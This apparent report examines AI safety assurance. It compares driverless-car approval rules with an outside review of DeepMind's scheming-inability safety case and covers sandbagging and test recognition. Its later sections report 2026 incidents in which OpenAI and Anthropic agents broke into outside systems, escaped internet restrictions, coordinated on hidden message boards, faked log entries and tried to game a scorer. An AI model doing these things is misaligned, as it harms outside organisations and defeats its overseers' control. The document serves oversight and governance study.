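Early signs are only useful if they are related to crashes. The European Commission tested some candidate measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are respectable, but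 the records come from human drivers. A driverless car may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and still fail in a way no human would, as Cruise's did.

Suppose a manufacturer's safety case claimed that its cars would brake hard for a nonexistent obstacle no more than once in 100,000 miles, and monitoring shows that they do it once in 20,000. The claim is false, although perhaps nobody has been hurt. SAE International proposed guidance that would treat a performance shortfall as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. This is sensible, because authorities shouldn't take a fleet off the road over every wrong estimate, but it also lets a manufacturer argue that any given false claim is harmless.

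Under the 1958 Agreement, the country that granted an approval must make sure the manufacturer corrects vehicles that do not conform. This rule works for a batch of cars with the wrong brakes, but it works less well for a mistaken safety case, because every car may match the approved design while the design is more dangerous than the manufacturer argued. The approval authority would then have to show that the design itself does not meet the regulation.

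The drafters know that this part is unfinished. In the spring of 2026 their working group listed monitoring and safety-case requirements among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement, and how to treat software updates among the practical problems still to work out (GlobalAutoRegs). The United Kingdom later raised questions about what a manufacturer must do after a car has stopped itself, including after a collision, as Cruise's car had done before it drove on.

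The time between audits matters too. The UN's older regulation on vehicle cybersecurity also relies on an approved management system, and its certificates last at most three years. If audits were that far apart, a company could release dozens of versions of its driving software between them. The FDA deals with software changes more directly by approving planned changes to medical software in advance.

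### Waymo's record and its auditors

Waymo, by comparison, has published far more than the law requires. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In a study of 25.3 million miles, written jointly with the insurer Swiss Re, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers. These results are strong evidence of how safe Waymo's cars were, though its own staff did much of the analysis, and the results cover only the places and software versions in use at the time.

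Waymo has also brought in outside auditors. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited its remote assistance programme, among other things. In remote assistance, staff supply information to the car while the software keeps driving. The UN working group lists remote assistance among the matters that the first version of the rules does not address, so a voluntary audit covers something an official one might miss. But a good result applies only to the training, staffing and procedures for that service. It does not show that the cars drive safely, or that the company corrects faults quickly in other parts of its business.

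In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software and later issued a recall, but the district reported further violations after an update meant to stop them. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record, pass an outside audit of one programme and still need several attempts to correct a specific dangerous behaviour. People outside Waymo could tell how the correction was going only because the district's buses carried cameras.

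### Can the audit become a paper exercise?

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports warned that, without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case there could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The approval system used in Europe and Japan addresses this concern by requiring a public authority to review the safety case before sale.

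The authority's own audit raises the same worry. Like the auditors in the railway and oil cases, an assessor could find a manufacturer's paperwork in order without learning whether its safety staff have ever delayed a release. Cruise could have shown an auditor a procedure for reporting crashes without giving any reason to suspect how staff would behave on the morning of 3 October.

The UN rules partly address this problem by combining different kinds of evidence. Confirmatory tests can show that a car is less safe than its safety case claims, and data from the road can reveal faults that both the safety case and the tests missed. An unsafe car should therefore eventually be detected even if its paperwork is perfect. This improves on the California permits, provided that authorities run the tests and read the data. However, the manufacturer collects and reports most of the road data, so a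 company that behaves as Cruise did can defeat the check. Recorders in the cars help, but an authority has to know that there is something to look for.

In a paper dated 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found that some of the regulation's requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. It asked whether the drafters should align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. A busy assessor will tend to work through the listed checks and may give little attention to a requirement that has none.

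Much will depend on the assessors. The regulation sets competence rules for approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether these rules also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and the United Kingdom replied that they bind only the authority that grants it. This spares small countries from hiring machine learning experts to repeat work done elsewhere. But a manufacturer could take its safety case to whichever competent authority seemed likely to scrutinize it least, and the other countries would have to accept the result.

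## Google DeepMind's safety case, reviewed from published documents

Six people reviewed a safety case for one of Google's AI models and published their findings in April 2026. They worked almost entirely from public documents and had no power to test the company's claims, whereas an assessor under the UN rules for driverless cars can check a manufacturer's claims on a test track. The reviewers found serious gaps in the argument but could not tell whether the company had dealt with them privately.

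Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, published the safety case in May 2025. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers call a model with such aims misaligned.

### An argument from inability

It is hard to prove that a model has no harmful aims, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them. The argument has three steps:

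1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a later model. It defines stealth as the ability to circumvent basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in.

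The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The harms it considered were sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions.

For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks its compliance. In one test of situational awareness, the model has to notice that one of its settings is preventing it from finishing a task. These tests are proxies, since nobody wants to test real sabotage, so DeepMind also had to argue that a model that fails them would fail at real sabotage.

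### What the reviewers did

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

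They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. The reviewer searches a safety case's claims, arguments and evidence for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

In the telephone company's safety case, which rested on 30,000 harmless test conversations, a defeater might be that every tester wrote in English, although a tenth of the customers write in Spanish. The company could run tests in Spanish or limit its claim to conversations in English. It could also leave the doubt unresolved, but it would then have to estimate the remaining risk and explain why it was acceptable.

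The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. They judged the safety case by the standard for a real release decision, although they could not establish that DeepMind had used the case to make one. DeepMind had cited the case in its published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro but elsewhere called this approach to misalignment exploratory.

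The strict standard looks fair because Google DeepMind later relied on the argument, however exploratory, to explain why a worrying test result was tolerable. In November 2025 the company reported that outside testers had found in Gemini 3 Pro a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Its own experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model did not have enough stealth and situational awareness.

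### Severe harm to whom, and from what?

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In an earlier paper, it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. That is understandable, but an outsider cannot check a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe. Barrett and colleagues had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

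DeepMind also did not say what system the claim covered. The harm a model can do depends on its tools, its memory, its permissions and the people checking its work. The reviewers described their own version of a realistic system, with eleven components, including safety monitors, logs and a person with authority to approve actions. By their account, DeepMind had tested only one of these components, the model.

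The safety case was equally vague about the environment. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers write test code can do much less damage than one that helps maintain Android or Google Search.

These omissions were easy to find. The reviewers identified most of their concerns on first reading, before they began the structured analysis. They write that if they had been in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

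### Two disasters that needed no stealth

The reviewers' most interesting objection is to the comparison with human employees. If ordinary oversight reliably stops people from causing severe harm, there should be few cases in which one ordinary change got past it and caused a disaster, and the reviewers offer two.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code. Within 45 minutes its software had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.

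In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, even though nobody was hiding anything. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth either.

Only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm by the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital's loss was well below their $1 billion threshold. Both examples were also accidents. DeepMind could reply that companies make huge numbers of software changes, and that a rare accident does not show that someone who wants to cause a disaster can do so at will. That would be a reasonable defence of a weaker claim, such as that oversight makes deliberate sabotage difficult, but not of the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its support for that claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

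DeepMind had raised related doubts itself, noting that a model can act faster than the people watching it and that a company might save money by supervising models less closely than staff. The reviewers criticize DeepMind for listing these doubts without resolving them or estimating the remaining risk.

### How much the tests proved

For each test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacked the abilities in real use.

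One reason was that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness all depended on whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers thought the eleven tests provided about as much evidence as three distinct ones would. A model might also fail such a test because it gives up easily or handles software tools badly, even though it understands its situation well.

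The small number of tests is a deeper problem. Barrett and colleagues write that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. There is no agreed target for scheming, and one in a billion may be the wrong one, but sixteen tests are far too few to support the claim that a model "could not" cause severe harm.

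### When the argument expires

DeepMind suggested that the safety case would hold for the model's "immediate successors" within about four months, but it did not tie this period to any measurable condition, such as a score at which the case would no longer be valid. The reviewers thought this was a serious omission because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities that AI developers are trying to build. For example, an assistant is more useful if it plans better and understands more about its surroundings.

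Later results support this. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a short summary of the next model and its test results, followed three months later. The new model succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. Its stealth scores were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

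DeepMind deserves credit for repeating the tests and publishing the results. It concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning of danger, because the model was inconsistent on the other challenges. If the reviewers are right that nine of the eleven tests measure much the same ability, that reasoning is not cautious enough. A model that passes three of the nine almost every time has arguably shown the ability, regardless of its results on the other six.

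Outside review can also lag behind the system it assesses. The reviewers needed three months, most of the period for which DeepMind expected the argument to hold, and their findings appeared eleven months after the safety case. By then DeepMind had released Gemini 3.1 Pro and, according to the list of versions in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, had replaced the version of its safety framework that the reviewers studied.

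### Four gaps that better tests would not fill

In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues argue that no safety case for a system capable of severe harm should rest on product tests alone. They identify four things such tests leave out, all concerning the company's capacity to keep the model safe, and think any one of them is enough to undermine confidence in a release.

Change control is first on their list. Unless the operator controls updates and tests again for unwanted effects, evidence about one version is of little use in judging the next. For example, CrowdStrike's product had passed its checks before the faulty update arrived.

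DeepMind ran its stealth and situational awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro on "a similar earlier version" of the model, and outside testers also worked on an earlier version. The company then compared the general capabilities of the earlier and final versions, found no material change, and applied the earlier results to the final model. This shortcut is sensible, but it is reliable only if the comparison would detect a change in the specific abilities being tested. An assessor could check this by taking past pairs of versions that performed similarly on general tests and comparing their results on the stealth tests.

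Another gap is the integrity of the test set-up. A fault in the test software can make a capable model look incapable. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, experts who read the records of Gemini 3 Pro's actions found that it had solved two challenges through shortcuts the designers had not intended. A developer that uses its own models to write or maintain test software has a further reason to want an independent check, because a misaligned model would then be involved in its own assessment.

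Organisational governance matters because a safety case assumes that oversight will stay as it was on the day of the test. DeepMind itself had warned that economic pressure might weaken oversight. The reviewers found no named authority in the safety case that could stop a release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's current policy on severe risks, adds little. In a single paragraph on governance, the company states that it has clearly defined responsibilities and procedures for escalating concerns. It does not name the people or committees responsible, and elsewhere it leaves decisions about release to "the appropriate governance function".

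Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports lawmakers' complaints that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul. They also objected that an early version had no substantive detail on outside testing. DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The dispute shows why outsiders want more than a company's assurances, since a company and its critics can read the same promise very differently. The delay does not show that Google skipped any tests.

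The last gap is in safety culture and competence. The reviewers wanted evidence that the people doing safety work are qualified, that the company learns from incidents, and that staff can report problems without fear of blame. Other industries set competence requirements for such jobs, but the reviewers saw nothing comparable for people who test AI models for danger. They see signs of the problem in DeepMind's admissions that its human comparison scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that some pass marks were "somewhat arbitrary".

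That evidence could equally support the opposite conclusion. DeepMind's researchers published the weak parts of their work, whereas the Nimrod safety case concealed its weaknesses. Such openness is one of the few signs of a healthy safety culture that an outsider can see in a document.

The same caution applies to all four gaps. The reviewers established that DeepMind omitted these matters from its safety case, which is a fair criticism of the case, but they could not establish that the company neglected them. Google has run enormous software systems for decades and presumably has extensive change control. An assessor would have to check from inside the company whether it covers updates to Gemini in the right way, as evaluators have begun to do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

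### Praise from the reviewers, and DeepMind's response

The reviewers praised DeepMind's decision to argue from inability, which is easier than proving that a model's aims are good. They also called the tests thoughtful and welcomed DeepMind's decision to release them publicly. They found the case more open about its structure and weaknesses than what other developers publish, and attributed its gaps to the immaturity of the field.

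They also worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. This is a real drawback of reviewing from public documents, because a developer that publishes a detailed argument is much easier to fault than one that publishes two vague pages.

Barrett and colleagues do not report any response from DeepMind to their draft, and the company does not appear to have replied in public. Its new framework covers some of the same ground but came out shortly before the review, so it should not be read as a reply. Google DeepMind now tracks stealth and situational awareness as a formal risk level. Once a model reaches that level, the company promises to assess misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google. But it requires a full safety case only at its higher "critical" levels, so a model could reach this level without anyone having to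 write one like that reviewed here.

### Ratings of published frameworks

Few groups can spend four person-months on every safety case, and many developers have not published one. Comparing companies' published safety frameworks takes less work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Henry Papadatos worked on both this study and the DeepMind review, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

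The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. The difference was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a post resembling a chief risk officer.

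The scores help hold companies to their commitments. For instance, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs between versions without a clear explanation. They also found many vague phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

However, a rating of this kind is only a limited check of a company's documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could raise its score by writing that an internal auditor reviews every release, even if the auditor had no staff. A low score is therefore a good reason to question a company, but a company with a high score may still need questioning.

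### When a model recognises the test

Another weakness of a safety case built on tests is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, or even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to this because they rely on failed tests as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Invented numbers can show the size of the damage. Suppose that a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that has the ability and uses it fully fails 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.75 times (0.95 / 0.20) as likely if the model lacks the ability. After one failure, an assessor who began with even odds should be about 83% confident that the model lacks it.

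Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and fail deliberately. It would fail in

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60,

or 60% of cases. The ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the assessor's confidence to about 61%. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. If a model that recognises one test recognises them all, the ratio can never rise above 2, however many tests the model fails, and confidence can never rise above about 67%.

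Nobody knows the true figure for any Gemini model. DeepMind had listed both sandbagging and awareness of being tested among the possible flaws in its argument. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind gave no reason to rule them out and used no technique to counter them. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed on purpose, and the simplest explanation for its low scores is that the tasks were difficult for it.

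The February 2026 results strengthen the doubt. Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had become much better at some tasks that measure situational awareness. The results are only indirect evidence, because those tasks did not measure whether the model could tell a test from real use, or whether it would hold back if it could. But they suggest that DeepMind's tests may become less trustworthy as models improve and the company needs the tests more.

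One partial check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which may include a remark that the prompt looks like a test. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of the reasoning records it examined from Gemini 3 Pro appeared comprehensible, and that 99.85% appeared informative about the model's answer. These figures are encouraging, but a comprehensible record can still leave something out, and DeepMind warns that future models may reason in less readable ways. The reviewers recommended that developers show representative records to outside assessors, who otherwise can see that a model failed a test but have little chance of finding out why.

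## How developers handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could only read what the company had written about its oversight. A series of incidents in 2026 showed how oversight worked in practice at two of its competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without being asked to, mostly while the developers were training or testing them. These incidents are some of the best public evidence on whether frontier developers notice a loss of safety and correct it in time.

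The largest was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When others learned of it | Correction, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic's own search, by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic paused some tests and training. In September it disclosed a fourth case that the search had missed |
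| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Government told on 10 September | Unclear |
| Agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI: first alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | August | OpenAI restricted the agents' access and resumed tests on 7 July. Agents were online again on 8 July |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July. OpenAI traced it on 20 July | 16 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and later paused some training |
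| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI stopped the run and paused most similar work |

Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach happened in April, so at least three months passed before the public heard of it.

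In the Medicare case, which concerns Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. Unless its own staff had noticed something, they had no reason to check what the agent had seen during that time. California's later complaint against OpenAI probably includes this case. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

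### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company describes these signs in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, though it should have had no internet access. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, so either discovery should have caused concern.

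On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared service. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened access. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

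According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Responders had found a message board eight days earlier, but that information didn't reach the people deciding whether testing could safely resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. The failure to act looks like the more serious problem, because on 27 June the alarm went off, staff understood roughly where it came from, and they could have stopped the test.

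In Dobbe's terms, the responders could observe the agents and act on them but had an inadequate model of how the agents behaved. They treated each episode as a local fault, much as the Nimrod's engineers treated fuel leaks as normal. The responders' mistake is easier to understand because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to do things that would look alarming anywhere else. But that is also a reason to set the rules for stopping such a test before it starts.

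OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, which might have helped. It used this software on many of its main training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym tests. If an assessor had asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning, OpenAI could have honestly said yes without revealing this gap. The assessor would have had to ask for a list of the work that the monitoring did not cover.

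OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what behaviour to look for. Even if the estimate is right, an alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to the one on 27 June.

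The company also now expects staff to pause the activity after any of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was not false, so this rule would have stopped the test if somebody had classed the alert as one of the most severe. Staff judgement will matter most in making that classification.

### How OpenAI traced the attack

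Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July, the company announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access to a computer cluster. A security alert about those systems led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July.

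On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so it might have identified OpenAI without help. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Tracing the attack took nine days from its start, much less than the 44 days Meta took to notice its account-recovery problem. But the attack lasted only about two and a half days, so it was over before OpenAI suspected anything. Operators of agents this fast need to detect trouble within hours.

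Stopping the model also took longer than tracing the attack. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models mainly responsible was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An assessor could test an operator's ability to stop a model in a drill, by naming one and timing how long the staff take to find and stop every copy.

### What the outside investigators saw

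OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's own account.

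The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR emphasized different causes of the incident. In its August post, OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

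The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents break into other systems to steal answers, moving the answers somewhere safer might help. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer.

METR and OpenAI agree that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may have been solvable but very hard. OpenAI could have spotted this warning in its own results before the attack by asking what persistent agents would do with tasks that no model had solved.

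The three investigators could not read all the material in six days because many of the records were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several mistakes in this analysis, expected there were more, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. It also estimated that about 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had faked, though the fakes it found were small and obvious.

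The investigators' findings improved when they had more access. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. One word appeared throughout these records, and the investigators assumed it referred to a phase of a project. During the third visit, when they had the larger set of records, they learned that it was an agent's name.

### What they could not examine

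The investigation covered the agents and left out nearly everything that would help to judge OpenAI as an operator. The investigators did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had run its own investigation, or whether its planned corrections would work. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agreed period began on 26 June, which excluded the sighting in May, and almost all of the records came from 7 July or later. So the 27 June decision to let the test continue has had no comparable outside examination.

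METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited it to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

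A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States, and legislation to compel it if companies refuse. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI agreed to two further visits after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and the report would have been much weaker without those visits.

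### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR had proposed a more thorough kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, and independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

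Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone or worked together. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned changes would remove it. To test a suspected cause, researchers could retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

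| What METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model that drove most of the attack |
| Complete records, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 records, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
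| Judgement on the planned corrections | None, because corrections were out of scope |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower investigation. That is sensible, because a developer may need to decide within days whether to restart a model. Developers also can't spend weeks or months on every incident, so somebody has to decide which ones are serious. If the developer decides alone, it may understate how serious an embarrassing incident was.

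*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry cover near misses as well as accidents, and that investigators use the data to review single cases and find patterns across many. A similar system for AI agents would have recorded the sighting in May, even though nobody outside OpenAI had been affected.

METR's questions are mostly about the model. Answering them would help explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Investigators examining the operator would also have to ask who saw each warning, whom they told, who had the power to stop the test, and what they stood to lose by stopping it. The answers could embarrass individual employees, so developers may resist these questions more than requests for data.

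### Do the pauses show that developers can correct themselves?

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also moved a quarter of its product engineers to full-time security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

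On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

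A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The case against the operators is strong. OpenAI missed or misjudged three warnings, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's precautions in early July failed within a day. Its August precautions were much more extensive but did not prevent the incident of 20 September. Anthropic took months to find its breaches, and its first search missed one.

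The developers' defenders can point out that OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack, let outsiders read its agents' reasoning, and published details that made it look bad, including the 27 June decision. Cruise, by contrast, had kept the worst fact about its crash from regulators. Pausing training and delaying a product are also expensive in a competitive industry, so they are better evidence of serious intent than a new policy document.

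Some of this openness was less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the attack to the authorities, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. OpenAI's unprompted disclosures reveal more about the company. In September it disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 18 November it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *Significant loss of control*). OpenAI took a few weeks to disclose this and said it was unsure of the cause.

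OpenAI seems to have become much more willing to stop work and disclose problems, but its ability to prevent and notice incidents remains in doubt. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging part of the record, because the company acted on a test result before releasing the model. On 20 September the restrictions failed again, but OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within about five days, much faster than it had responded to the signs in May. One faster response is too little evidence of a trend, and any incident that went unnoticed would be missing from the record.

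The developers also began to give outside evaluators more access, under agreements that followed these incidents.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them, and that it misled the public about how unsafe its products were. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants money and a court order to change the company's practices.

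OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with the attorney general. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported their systems breaking into places they should not have been. This supports the claim that the problem is common but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI responded badly. Altman has called the Hugging Face incident a mistake and rejected California's description of the company. He argues that some risks appear only in real use, so developers need to release systems gradually. This is a weak defence in the Hugging Face case,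 because the agents were in an internal test that was supposed to be isolated.

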